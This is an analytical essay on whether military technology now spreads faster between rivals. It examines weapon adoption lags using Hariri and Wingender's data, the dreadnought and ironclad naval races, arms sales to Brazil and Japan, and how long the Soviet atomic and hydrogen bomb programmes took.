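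If states took an average of 20 years to adopt a weapon from the 1860s and 10 years to adopt one from the 1960s, the equation would assign the whole difference to the two values of b(j), and the estimates in the table could be the same as if spread had not accelerated. This is sensible for explaining why France adopted a weapon before Peru did. But the same constants would also absorb the waves that interest Milner and Solstad, which affect all states at once.

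Hariri and Wingender do not report the constants, so readers cannot plot them against the dates of the weapons. A downward slope would be hard to interpret anyway, because the estimates leave out states that had not adopted a weapon by 2023, which brings in the bias from unfinished cases. The third generation of main battle tanks dates from 1980, so no recorded lag for it can be longer than 43 years, whereas a state could take up to 125 years to adopt the recoil brake and still count. For a map of average lags by country, Hariri and Wingender avoid part of the problem by assigning a lag of 50 years to every state that never adopted. In both exercises they exclude armed drones and stealth fighters, because these are still early in their diffusion. This is reasonable for comparing countries, but a test of the trend would have to include them as unfinished cases.

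Such a test would measure how long each weapon took to spread and compare only weapons of similar cost. The dataset contains most of the necessary information. Even if spread times had fallen, though, a more active arms market could account for the entire drop.

### Lags among the leading powers

The map shows an average adoption lag of between five and ten years over the two centuries for the leading states, which are the United States, Russia and those of Western Europe. Prussia, and later Germany, led for most of the nineteenth century, and the United States led for most of the twentieth.

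The figure understates how long a great power took to catch up when it was behind, because it includes a lag of zero for each weapon the power had first. A state that led on a third of the weapons and had an average lag of seven years must have averaged ten and a half years on the rest. Some lags ended when a power bought the weapon, so making its own equivalent may have taken longer.

Hariri and Wingender's notes on individual weapons also date some of the first followers:

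| Weapon | First | First dated rival or rivals | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breech-loading rifle | Prussia, 1848 | Most other states, between 1864 and 1870 | 16 to 22 |
| Rifled field gun | Britain, France and Prussia, late 1850s | | About 0 |
| Practical breech-loading artillery | Krupp of Germany, 1873 | France, 1877 | 4 |
| Field gun with recoil brake | France, 1898 | Germany, 1904 | 6 |
| Tank | Britain, 1916 | Germany, 1918 | 2 |
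| Metal monoplane fighter | Soviet Union, 1934 | Germany, 1937 | 3 |

The lag falls from about twenty years in the first row to three in the last, but the fall disappears without the rifle, whose lag was mostly time spent waiting. The near-tie over rifled guns in the 1850s resembles the tie between Germany and Britain over the first jet fighters in 1944. The tank's short lag comes from the middle of a world war and the monoplane's from the years before the next one, both times when rivals had unusually strong reasons to hurry. Six cases are too few to rule out a modest decline, but lags of a few years were already normal among industrial powers in the nineteenth century.

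How much such a lag matters depends partly on how soon the next generation arrives. The first tanks of each generation appeared in 1916, 1940, 1948, 1960 and 1980. A rival six years late with the 1940 tank was behind for three quarters of the time before the next generation appeared, but the same delay with the 1960 tank left it behind for less than a third. Even if catch-up times stay constant, a rival can therefore be behind for much more of one period than another.

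### Better weapons and victory

Hariri and Wingender also use the dataset to look at how much superior weapons helped in war. For 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, they counted how many of the listed technologies each side had adopted by the year before the war. States that started a war won 70 per cent of the time, counting a draw as half a win. The figure was 89 per cent for those with more advanced weapons than their target and 50 per cent for those with less advanced weapons.

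Part of this 39-percentage-point gap comes from other advantages, since states with better weapons also tend to be richer and larger. The gap falls to 29 points after controlling for differences in material capabilities, and to 22 after also controlling for democracy. In another estimate, states that adopted more new weapons than their opponent during the war were 26 points more likely to win. This suggests that catching up during a war can still help, although winning may also make it easier to rearm.

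Hariri and Wingender leave the question of causes open, with good reason, because governments choose which wars to start. A government that attacks with superior weapons may have waited for a weak opponent. The comparison also treats a state ahead by one technology the same as a state ahead by ten. It supports the general belief that better weapons help win wars, but it cannot show how much a two-year lead over an equally rich rival would help.

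### Civilian technology

Records of civilian technology are much larger, so they offer a better chance of finding a trend, but they may not be a good guide to weapons because armies and private firms decide differently. In 1779 the British Navy Board ordered copper sheathing for the hulls of its largest warships, and by 1786 the whole Royal Navy had it. Merchant shipowners had to be persuaded one by one. Only three per cent of the merchant ships registered with Lloyd's of London had copper in 1786, and only 18 per cent by 1816.

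In *Jumping the Gun* (2023), the same two researchers, Hariri and Wingender, also report that 29 military technologies spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did. Their article *Arms Technology and the Coercive Imbalance Outside Western Europe* finds that arms also spread faster than civilian technology. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, on the JOP Blog, compares lags by region and finds that in every region except Western Europe, most countries are closer to the frontier in arms than in development.

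The most likely reason is that a government can buy modern rifles without having a modern economy. If so, the rapid spread of arms is weak evidence of rapid catch-up, because it largely reflects how many states have weapons they could not have made.

*The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid 2017) reports an apparently contrary result, finding no significant difference between the spread of military and civilian inventions after allowing for other influences. Schmid used citations in later patents to trace the spread of inventions patented by organisations that serve the military. Many scholars believe that military inventions spread less than civilian ones, because secrecy, export controls and procurement rules keep defence firms apart from the rest of the economy. Schmid also found that it made no difference whether a government agency or a firm held the patent, but that inventions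 from organisations with more technological experience spread more.

The two results are compatible, because Hariri and Wingender track the spread of finished weapons to governments, whereas Schmid tracks the spread of ideas to later inventions. His result bears on published science as a cause of catch-up, because it suggests that the military knowledge inventors record in patents spreads about as well as civilian knowledge. But secret inventions and tacit knowledge do not appear in patents, and a citation does not show that a rival army fielded anything.

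The best-known evidence of acceleration is *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. They studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over about two centuries, and used the later growth in each technology's use to estimate when it had arrived in a country. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag varied widely between technologies and countries. Newer technologies arrived sooner after their invention than older ones. The lag shrank throughout the period, so the acceleration began long before computers or recent globalisation.

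Leaving out unfinished cases may explain some of the decline, but probably not all of it, because mobile phones and the internet reached nearly every country within a few decades. The claim that adoption lags have shortened across the world therefore looks sound, at least for civilian technology.

This doesn't show that leads between great powers have become shorter, because most of the 166 countries were never near the frontier, and they dominate the average. If the second country always adopted a weapon five years after the first, while the typical poor country's lag fell from 100 years to 20, the average would fall steeply but the leader's head start would still be five years.

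In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the lags of poor countries have converged on those of rich ones, so new technologies now reach poor countries relatively soon after rich ones. But poor countries then use fewer units per head, and this gap has widened. Convergence of this kind mostly removes very long lags, which were rare among the leading powers.

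The finding about intensity concerns rich and poor countries, so it need not hold between two great powers. But it shows a weakness in any count of first adoptions. If a state fields a dozen jet fighters six years after its rival, Hariri and Wingender's dataset records a lag of six years, even if the rival has a thousand by then.

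## The dreadnought battleship and the arms trade, 1906–1914

Hariri and Wingender left warships out of their dataset, but a battleship was the most complex and expensive weapon a state could own before the First World War. Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought in December 1906, and Germany and the United States had comparable ships of their own about three years later. Brazil had no industry capable of building one, but it bought one from a British firm, so its adoption lag was about as short as the catch-up times of the two industrial powers.

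### What made older battleships obsolete

A typical battleship of 1900 had four heavy guns, usually 12-inch, and a larger number of medium ones. Better gunnery was pushing the expected range of battle out to about 6,000 yards (5,500 metres). At that distance gunners had to watch for the splashes of their shells and correct their aim before firing again. Splashes from the medium guns made it hard to tell where the heavy shells had fallen. New long-range torpedoes gave captains another reason to keep their distance, which made the medium guns even less useful.

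Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns and no medium ones. Eight of them could fire to the same side, twice as many as on an older ship. Steam turbines drove it at 21 knots, about three knots faster than most existing battleships, so its captain could usually choose the range at which to fight.

The main idea behind the dreadnought was in print before the ship was built. In 1903 the Italian naval engineer Vittorio Cuniberti, whose own navy had not taken up his proposals, described an ideal battleship for Britain in the yearbook *Jane's Fighting Ships*, with twelve 12-inch guns and a speed of 24 knots. Designers in Japan, the United States and Germany were working on similar ships before Britain started to build. The dockyard at Portsmouth screened the building slip and tried to suggest that the ship was nothing unusual, but by then secrecy could not protect much.

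### Deciding and building

The table lists the first all-big-gun battleship of Britain and five other countries. Intervals are counted by calendar month, and those in the last column start from December 1906.

| Ship | Ordered | Keel laid | In service | Months from keel to service | Months after Dreadnought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought (Britain) | 1905 | October 1905 | December 1906 | 14 | 0 |
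| Nassau (Germany) | May 1906 | July 1907 | October 1909 | 27 | 34 |
| Michigan (United States) | March 1906 | December 1906 | January 1910 | 37 | 37 |
| Minas Geraes (Brazil, built in Britain) | Early 1907 | April 1907 | January 1910 | 33 | 37 |
| Kawachi (Japan) | 1907 | April 1909 | March 1912 | 35 | 63 |
| Courbet (France) | 1910 | September 1910 | November 1913 | 38 | 83 |

Germany and the United States spent none of the lag deciding whether to build, because both had ordered their ships before Dreadnought was finished. German design work began in 1903. Wilhelm II approved a version with only heavy guns in March 1905, more than six months before the British laid Dreadnought's keel. His designers had learned about an earlier British class, the Lord Nelsons, and estimated what the British would build next. The American navy began its design in 1904 and then worked slowly.

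Most of the difference came from the shipyards. If the yard at Wilhelmshaven had built Nassau in 14 months, as Portsmouth built Dreadnought, Germany would have been 21 months behind rather than 34. But the 14-month figure understates Portsmouth's building time, because the yard had stockpiled steel and started making parts in May 1905, five months before the formal start. It also saved time by simplifying the hull, using a small number of standard plates and requiring up to 3,000 men to work a 69-hour week. Britain's next dreadnought, Bellerophon, took 26 months.

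Germany also had to widen the Kaiser Wilhelm Canal, which connected its Baltic and North Sea bases, because its new ships were too big for it. In 1906 parliament voted money for this and for larger docks, but the canal work lasted until the summer of 1914.

Japan was the first to lay the keel of a battleship designed as an all-big-gun ship, Satsuma, in May 1905. The plan called for twelve 12-inch guns, but because of a shortage it got only four, plus twelve 10-inch guns. France's long lag was mostly a matter of choice. It had the shipyards and gunmakers it needed but started six more battleships of the older mixed type, and nearly four years passed between Dreadnought's commissioning and the laying of Courbet's keel. Building then took about as long as in Japan or the United States. Treating France as the first follower would give a catch-up time of seven years, less than half of it due to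 engineering.

### Was Nassau comparable?

In Gilli and Gilli's account, Germany clearly succeeded in building a ship comparable to Dreadnought and challenged British superiority with it. Nassau could fire eight heavy guns to one side, as Dreadnought could, though it needed twelve guns to do so. Its guns were 11-inch rather than 12-inch, but they were good weapons with a longer range. The ship was about a knot slower because it used older piston steam engines.

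Those engines were the main shortcoming. The British engineer Charles Parsons had invented the steam turbine in 1884 and demonstrated it in 1897, when his yacht Turbinia ran through a naval review at up to 34 knots. The German navy's construction department still advised against turbines for heavy ships in 1905, mainly because of their cost. Parsons's company held a monopoly and wanted a royalty of a million marks for each engine, and German firms were not ready to make turbines on a large scale until 1910. Germany's first turbine-driven battleship, Kaiser, entered service in August 1912. It also had 12-inch guns and could reach 21 knots. If catching up means matching Dreadnought in all these respects, Germany took five years and eight months.

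The new technology spread slowly partly because of patents. The political scientist Robert Farley, writing in The Diplomat, lists intellectual property among the legal barriers that Gilli and Gilli neglect, and the German turbines in their own case study are a good example. But licensing patents also helped technology spread. Dreadnought's armour was Krupp cemented steel, a German invention that British armour makers produced under licence.

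Germany never caught up with Britain in the number of ships. At Jutland in 1916, the largest naval battle of the war, the British fleet had 28 dreadnought battleships to Germany's 16, and nine of the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers to Germany's five. British shipbuilding capacity and money sustained this advantage long after Germany had matched the design.

The lead in design was worth much less while it lasted. Britain had decided to finish testing Dreadnought before ordering more ships like it, so for more than two years it had only one such battleship in service, though the first battlecruisers joined it in 1908. Britain and Germany were at peace throughout. By the time they went to war, newer ships had outclassed Dreadnought, and its only notable action was ramming and sinking a submarine.

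### Gloire and Warrior

Catch-up was faster in the naval race of the 1850s than in the one of the 1900s, so catch-up times did not fall steadily. France ordered Gloire, the first seagoing ironclad, in March 1858 and had it in service by August 1860. Its wooden sides carried iron plates up to 12 centimetres thick, which could keep out the explosive shells that had made plain wooden warships so vulnerable. Britain ordered Warrior in May 1859 and commissioned it in August 1861, about one year after Gloire entered service.

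| | Order | In service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloire (France) | March 1858 | August 1860 | 29 |
| Warrior (Britain) | May 1859 | August 1861 | 27 |

Britain ordered its ship, Warrior, 14 months after France but built it two months faster, so the whole lag came from the delay in ordering. Warrior was also the better ship. It was larger and faster, with an all-iron hull that Britain's bigger iron industry made easier to build.

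Britain's earlier experience with armoured vessels helped. During the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, France, then Britain's ally, had shared its plans for armoured floating batteries, slow vessels for attacking forts, and Britain had built several. Three French batteries had come through a bombardment of the Russian fort at Kinburn in 1855 almost unharmed, which showed that the armour worked.

Both races are famous, so they probably overstate how fast navies usually copied one another. But the case for acceleration relies on examples like these, and the lag grew from one year in 1861 to nearly three in 1909. This does not establish a slowdown, since the second lag would have been under two years if German yards had built as fast as Portsmouth. The two races do suggest that industrial powers could match each other's best warships in one to three years well before the twentieth-century developments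 that supposedly sped up the spread of military technology.

### How Brazil got a dreadnought

When Dreadnought appeared, Brazil halted work on three smaller battleships it had ordered from the Newcastle firm Armstrong and asked for dreadnoughts instead. Armstrong delivered Minas Geraes in 1910, and its rival Vickers delivered a sister ship, São Paulo, later that year. Minas Geraes had twelve 12-inch guns, and ten of them could fire to the same side, compared with eight on Dreadnought, so its broadside was heavier. Brazil could not build a battleship itself, but it had a dreadnought nearly four years before France did.

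Jonathan Grant's *Rulers, Guns, and Money* (2007), a history of the global arms trade in the age of imperialism, explains that arms makers, including the British firms, sold abroad because they could not survive on orders from their own governments. Grant argues that they pursued their own profits rather than acting as agents of their countries, as an older view held. They persuaded their governments that sales would bring prestige and influence over the buyers. Bankers and manufacturers often worked against their own diplomats, because modern weapons could help weaker states resist the empires. Ethiopia, for example, bought weapons from Italy before Italy tried to conquer it.

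Private shipbuilders had an especially strong need for foreign battleship orders. A yard that could build a battleship needed huge slips, cranes and gun pits, which cost money even when idle, and the British navy gave much of its work to its own dockyards. Foreign orders kept the private yards busy between British orders. They also gave the navy access to more building capacity in wartime than it paid for in peacetime. A customer choosing between several firms had no reason to accept an older design, so the firms competed by offering their newest.

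Bidding could spread designs. When Argentina wanted dreadnoughts to counter Brazil's, it invited proposals from shipbuilders in several countries, rejected them all, and issued new requirements that drew on the best features of the proposals. Shipbuilders complained that Argentina was passing their ideas to their competitors. American yards won the contract.

A market like this lets any country with credit adopt new weapons quickly, but the buyer depends on the seller. In November 1910 sailors on Brazil's new dreadnoughts mutinied against flogging and threatened to shell Rio de Janeiro. Afterwards the government distrusted the crews, and the ships deteriorated. Brazil ordered a third dreadnought from Armstrong but ran short of money and sold it, unfinished, to the Ottoman Empire in 1913. In August 1914 Britain seized that ship and another that Vickers had built for the Ottomans, and added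 both to its own fleet. The Ottoman government had already paid for both ships, and its sailors had arrived in England to collect the one from Armstrong.

Spain tried a middle course, with British firms helping to run a shipyard at Ferrol and supplying parts and expertise. The yard produced Spain's first dreadnought in 1913, but a wartime shortage of British materials delayed the third until 1921. It is not obvious whether these ships count as Spain's own under the definition of catch-up time used here.

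### Japan learns to build its own

Japan used the same market to learn how to build its own warships. Gilli and Gilli note that most of its warships in 1905 were British-made. Under a policy to "copy, improve and innovate", Japan bought selected foreign ships, analysed and tested them exhaustively, and then built improved versions. A shortage of heavy guns, which are harder to make than hulls, spoiled Satsuma, the first battleship built in Japan. In 1907 Armstrong and Vickers became partners in a new Japanese steelworks, set up partly to make guns.

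Gilli and Gilli write that by 1912 or 1913 Japan could commission two super-dreadnoughts (ships with guns larger than 12 inches) that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. They probably mean the battlecruisers Kongō and Hiei. The achievement is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the British firm Vickers designed both ships and built Kongō in Britain, delivering it in August 1913. Vickers sold Japan a ship with 14-inch guns when the largest in the British fleet were 13.5-inch. The naval dockyard at Yokosuka built Hiei with many British parts and completed it in August 1914.

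But Japan was learning to build such ships itself. Two private Japanese yards completed the last two ships of the class in 1915, and later that year the dockyard at Kure completed Fusō, a battleship of Japanese design with twelve 14-inch guns. In 1920 Japan commissioned Nagato, the first battleship with 16-inch guns. By then, Gilli and Gilli report, Japanese yards could build warships as good as or better than any other navy's.

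Japan took fifteen years to get from laying Satsuma's keel to Nagato. A list of single weapons would miss this, showing Japan only as five years behind with Kawachi and ahead with Nagato. Buying ships helped Japan catch up faster because it also bought designs, parts and training, and kept building at home. Brazil bought ships of similar quality but learned little about making them, because it did not pay for the same help. Japan's war with Russia in 1904 and 1905 had given it a strong reason to pay for that help.

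### When a leader should hold back

A leader that expects rivals to copy its weapons within three years may do better to hide them. *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology* (Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore, 2011) models this choice. The leader can withhold an innovation while its existing weapons still give it an advantage, and release it only to outdo a rival that is about to field something better.

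Suppose, for example, that the leader has 40 battleships and its rival has 20, each worth one point, so the leader is ahead by 20 points. A new type of battleship is worth three points, but its arrival halves the value of every old ship. If the leader introduces it, its advantage in old ships falls from 20 points to 10. To make up the loss, the leader needs at least four more new ships than the rival.

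- If the rival follows after three years and the leader builds two ships a year in the meantime, the leader gets six ahead. Its advantage is 10 + 18 = 28 points, so releasing the new type pays.
- If the rival follows after one year, the leader gets only two ahead. Its advantage is 10 + 6 = 16 points, and it would have done better to wait.
- If the leader waits too long and the rival builds three new ships first, the leader's advantage falls to 10 − 9 = 1 point.

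Shorter catch-up times make withholding a new weapon more attractive, provided the leader can anticipate a rival's move and respond quickly. A leader with a large stock of old weapons has the most to lose from making them obsolete.

Nineteenth-century British policy was close to this. In 1858 Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for the navy's ship designs, advised that Britain should not introduce costly new types of warship until foreign powers forced it to. France did so with Gloire, and Britain responded by building Warrior. Dreadnought seems to break this rule, and some British admirals said so. Frederick Richards, a former head of the navy, complained that Britain had in effect scrapped its own fleet when it was at its strongest.

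The defence of building Dreadnought is that the old fleet's advantage was about to disappear anyway. By the time Portsmouth laid the ship's keel in October 1905, Japan had begun Satsuma, and Germany and the United States were both preparing all-big-gun ships. These dates make the defence fairly convincing, though not conclusive. Michigan took about 20 months from its launch in May 1908 to its commissioning, so Britain could have waited for that launch and still finished first if it had built as fast as Portsmouth did in 1906. At the normal British rate of about 26 months, it would have finished second. Waiting would therefore have required Britain to repeat Portsmouth's exceptional speed, with guns and turrets available at short notice.

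### Farley's objection

Gilli and Gilli contrast Germany's quick reply to Dreadnought with China's harder task of matching an American stealth fighter, and they attribute the difference to the growing complexity of weapons. Farley objects that the two cases differ in kind, because Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth needed cutting-edge research. He also points out that Japan and the United States had the idea for such a ship first but built more slowly. He thinks precision-guided munitions would be a better modern counterpart, since they also combine existing technologies, and China seems to have mastered them more effectively than stealth.

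He calls Dreadnought an "architectural" innovation, a term from management research for one that mainly changes how components are arranged. A modular innovation changes the components but keeps their arrangement, a radical one changes both, and an incremental one changes little.

The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*. They agree that radical innovations are harder to copy, but say that architectural ones are hard too, because they disrupt what firms already know how to do. They also dispute that Dreadnought was architectural, since several of its components were new. Turbines had not reached warships until the late 1890s, and the instruments for aiming guns at long range were still developing when the ship entered service. The British navy did not choose between two competing aiming systems until 1913. They add that, by the same standard, the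 stealth fighter was architectural too, because it improved on components from earlier aircraft. Their main argument is that they are trying to explain a change over 150 years, during which complexity grew so much that the type of innovation hardly matters.

The German dates support Farley more than the Gillis. Germany matched Dreadnought's arrangement of guns in under three years but took nearly six to put turbines in a battleship. It was therefore slow to acquire the ship's new technology, the turbines, even if royalties and official scepticism explain much of the delay. Germany also imitated less than the Gillis' comparison implies, because it had thought of the all-big-gun design independently and was working on it before Dreadnought existed.

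Their last argument could still be right, but comparing one pair of weapons cannot establish it. If the early weapon combined familiar parts and the later one required new science, the lag would have lengthened even if each kind of weapon had stayed as hard to copy as before. Using precision-guided munitions, as Farley suggests, would avoid that problem because the two weapons compared would be of the same kind. He also argues that the spread of some weapons, including cruise missiles, chemical weapons and even nuclear weapons, depends mainly on whether governments choose to pay for them. France's seven years without a dreadnought fit that description well.

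## The atomic and hydrogen bombs

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and a comparable hydrogen bomb three years after the first American one. These lags were no shorter than the almost three years Germany took to match Dreadnought, even though published research and spies helped Soviet physicists a great deal. Espionage probably brought the first Soviet bomb forward by one to three years, but finding uranium and building reactors took most of the time. Most countries that started later took longer still, although the science was better known by then.

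### First tests

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make light hydrogen nuclei fuse, which can release hundreds of times as much energy.

| State | First fission test | Years after the US | First two-stage fusion test | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 0 | November 1952 | 0 |
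| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | November 1955 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | November 1957 | 5.0 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | August 1968 | 15.8 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | June 1967 | 14.6 |
| India | May 1974 | 28.8 | Claimed in 1998, disputed | |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 52.9 | None | |
| North Korea | October 2006 | 61.2 | Claimed in 2017 | |

Israel and South Africa built atomic bombs without an acknowledged test. The Soviet Union was the only country in the table that was both a rival of the United States in the late 1940s and able to respond, so its dates give the catch-up times. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) compares the bomb with radar and stealth and describes the American nuclear lead as relatively short.

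The date of a country's first test only approximates when it fielded the weapon. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan within a month of its first test. *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995), which summarises the standard history of the Soviet project by David Holloway of Stanford University, notes that the Soviet Union had no significant atomic force at the time of its first test in August 1949. The four years between the two countries' first tests are therefore a low estimate of the catch-up time.

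The Soviet Union took either nine months or three years to match the American hydrogen bomb, depending on which Soviet test one counts. The American device tested in November 1952 had two stages. Radiation from a fission bomb compressed a separate container of fusion fuel, and designers could make that second stage almost as large as they liked. In August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb surrounded by layers of fusion fuel and uranium. It released about 400 kilotons, the equivalent of 400,000 tons of TNT, while the American device had released about 10 megatons, 25 times as much. Most of the Soviet bomb's energy came from fission, and the design could not be made much more powerful. Three years is the better measure because the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb until November 1955.

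The lag can reasonably be considered shorter. The American device of 1952 used liquid hydrogen fuel that had to be kept extremely cold, and it weighed more than 70 tonnes, so no aircraft could carry it. The layered Soviet device was small enough for a bomber. Measured from March 1954, when the United States tested its first two-stage design that could be made into a practical bomb, the lag is only 20 months. Anyone who counts the layered device as a hydrogen bomb could argue that the Soviet Union was first to have one it could deliver.

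### What physicists knew in 1939

In January 1939 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, published evidence that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. By April a group in Paris had reported in the journal *Nature* that each split releases several neutrons. Those neutrons could split more nuclei, so any competent physicist could see that a chain reaction might be possible. Researchers around the world published about a hundred papers on fission within a year.

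The papers did not settle how much uranium a bomb would need. If it needed many tons, no aircraft could carry it. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at the University of Birmingham, had published a method for calculating the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. In 1940 he and another refugee, Otto Frisch, used it to argue in a secret memorandum that a few kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which has a larger share of the rare isotope that splits easily, would be enough. A British government committee known as MAUD checked the argument and reported in July 1941 that 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) would be enough.

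Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, meanwhile worked from the same published paper. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says they calculated a critical mass of 10 kilograms in 1941, but the German invasion stopped the work before they could publish it. Both figures were too low for a bare sphere of uranium, but close enough to show that a bomb was practical. This is good evidence that published science helped, because two groups who could not consult each other got almost the same answer to the most important question, and the Soviet group did so before its government had received any stolen research.

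But the published science was not enough by itself. German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world, yet it never worked out the critical mass properly and did not seriously try to build a bomb. British intelligence secretly recorded captured German physicists as they heard the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first doubted the news, and was then unclear about how much material a bomb required. Historians disagree about whether he made a mistake, lacked interest or held back on purpose.

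By the middle of 1940 American physicists had largely stopped publishing on fission, to keep their results from Germany. A review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* describes how Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, correctly inferred from the missing articles that the Americans were working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin in 1942 to urge a Soviet project. In Holloway's account, information about German research prompted Stalin's order of September 1942, and the project then began very slowly. Popular histories often credit Flerov's letter with starting the project, as yawboadu does in *How the First Five Nuclear Powers Built Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs*, but it probably mattered less than they suggest.

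### What American officials expected

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, warned that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up with the United States in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, expected the Soviet Union to take as long as twenty years.

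Groves's forecast makes more sense given his belief that the world had little uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium, another possible source of bomb material. If he had been right, Soviet physicists could have known how to make a bomb and still lacked the material for one.

In the summer of 1949 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*. The Soviet Union tested one within weeks. The spies whom the CIA did not know about cannot fully explain its error, because Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union would have succeeded before mid-1953 even without spies. The agency must also have underestimated Soviet science and industry, or the priority that Stalin gave the project.

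### Fuchs and the other spies

Soviet intelligence learned of the bomb early but did little with the information. John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviets, supplied the MAUD report, which reached Moscow by October 1941. The German army was then approaching the city, and a bomb that might take three years to build was less urgent. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected a trap to make the Soviet Union waste money. Britain was Moscow's main source on the Manhattan Project for a couple of years because Soviet agents kept failing to recruit their targets in the United States, according to another interview published by the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

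Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, first saw the stolen papers in late 1942. He wrote that they allowed his team to bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". He could not tell his colleagues where the ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in seminars and let them redo the work independently. This checked the information but also used up some of the time the theft had saved.

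The most valuable material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. He described implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it becomes critical, and he supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its components and main dimensions. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, also passed on information about implosion.

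In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified another Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, Oscar Seborer. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that an associate credited him with handing over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but what he knew is still uncertain. His reports would have shortened the Soviet bomb project further only if they contained something that Fuchs and Hall had left out.

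Four years of intelligence had given Stalin good information about the American project before Hiroshima, but he made the Soviet project a low priority. As late as May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. The public demonstration of the bomb in August led Stalin to set up a crash programme that month, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense.

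### Uranium, reactors and plutonium

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Geologists knew of some deposits in Central Asia, but nobody had developed them, and the Jáchymov mine in Czechoslovakia was too small. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains, in the Soviet zone of Germany. Eastern Europe supplied most of the uranium for the early Soviet bomb project.

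The programme needed uranium before then to build an experimental reactor. In 1945 Khariton and his colleague Isaak Kikoin went to Germany and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that the find saved a year on the first reactor. American forces had already removed 1,000 tons from another part of what became the Soviet zone. They had also bombed a German plant that made uranium metal, to keep it out of Soviet hands.

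Official figures for 1951 show that more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospected or mined in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000 worked in the laboratories, enrichment plants and plutonium centre, where stolen designs were most useful.

A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which chemists then extract for a bomb. The dates of the main steps show where the Soviet Union was behind:

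| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction in a reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 48 |
| Start of the first large plutonium reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | 45 |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 |

The Soviet Union achieved its first chain reaction 48 months after the United States and built its first bomb 49 months after. Despite having the American design, it took about as long as the United States to get from one to the other. Without stolen information it might have fallen further behind at each step, because the war had just killed some 27 million of its people and left much of its industry in ruins. But the lag seems to have come mainly from starting late, and knowing how the bomb worked does not seem to have made the industrial work quick.

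### How much time espionage saved

Holloway thinks the spies were important but that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. On that estimate, espionage saved roughly one and a half to three years, and catching up would otherwise have taken six or seven years. MiGFlug's history gives the usual estimate of the time saved as one to two years.

The date of a later Soviet test supports the lower end of this range. The bomb tested in August 1949 was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. In September 1951 the Soviet Union tested its own design, which was lighter and nearly twice as powerful. Soviet designers had given priority to the copy, so they might have finished their own bomb sooner if they had never seen the American design. Copying it therefore probably saved two years at most. The time saved by the other stolen information, on reactors and on extracting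 plutonium, is harder to estimate.

Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union, even though Fuchs and other British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and Britain had legitimately learned much of what he gave to Moscow. The British government did not formally decide to build a bomb until January 1947, and it spent far less than the Soviet Union. If knowledge of the design had been the main obstacle, Britain should have tested a bomb before the Soviet Union did.

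Espionage seems to have mattered even less for the hydrogen bomb. Holloway concludes that Soviet scientists developed it independently. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for the weapon, but they did not work, and British police arrested him before the Americans found the two-stage design in 1951. The Soviet Union was still only three years behind, compared with four for the atomic bomb. By then it had reactors, uranium mines and experienced designers. Two cases are too few to isolate the effect of espionage, but the hydrogen bomb shows that two industrial powers could stay about three years apart without much spying.

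### What the monopoly was worth

The American lead lasted four years, but the United States had only nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. Fuchs passed on enough information for the Soviet leaders to know that the number was small. American and British officials discussed using the bomb as a "master card" in negotiations over Eastern Europe, but according to Carnegie Quarterly they devised no clear strategy for doing so.

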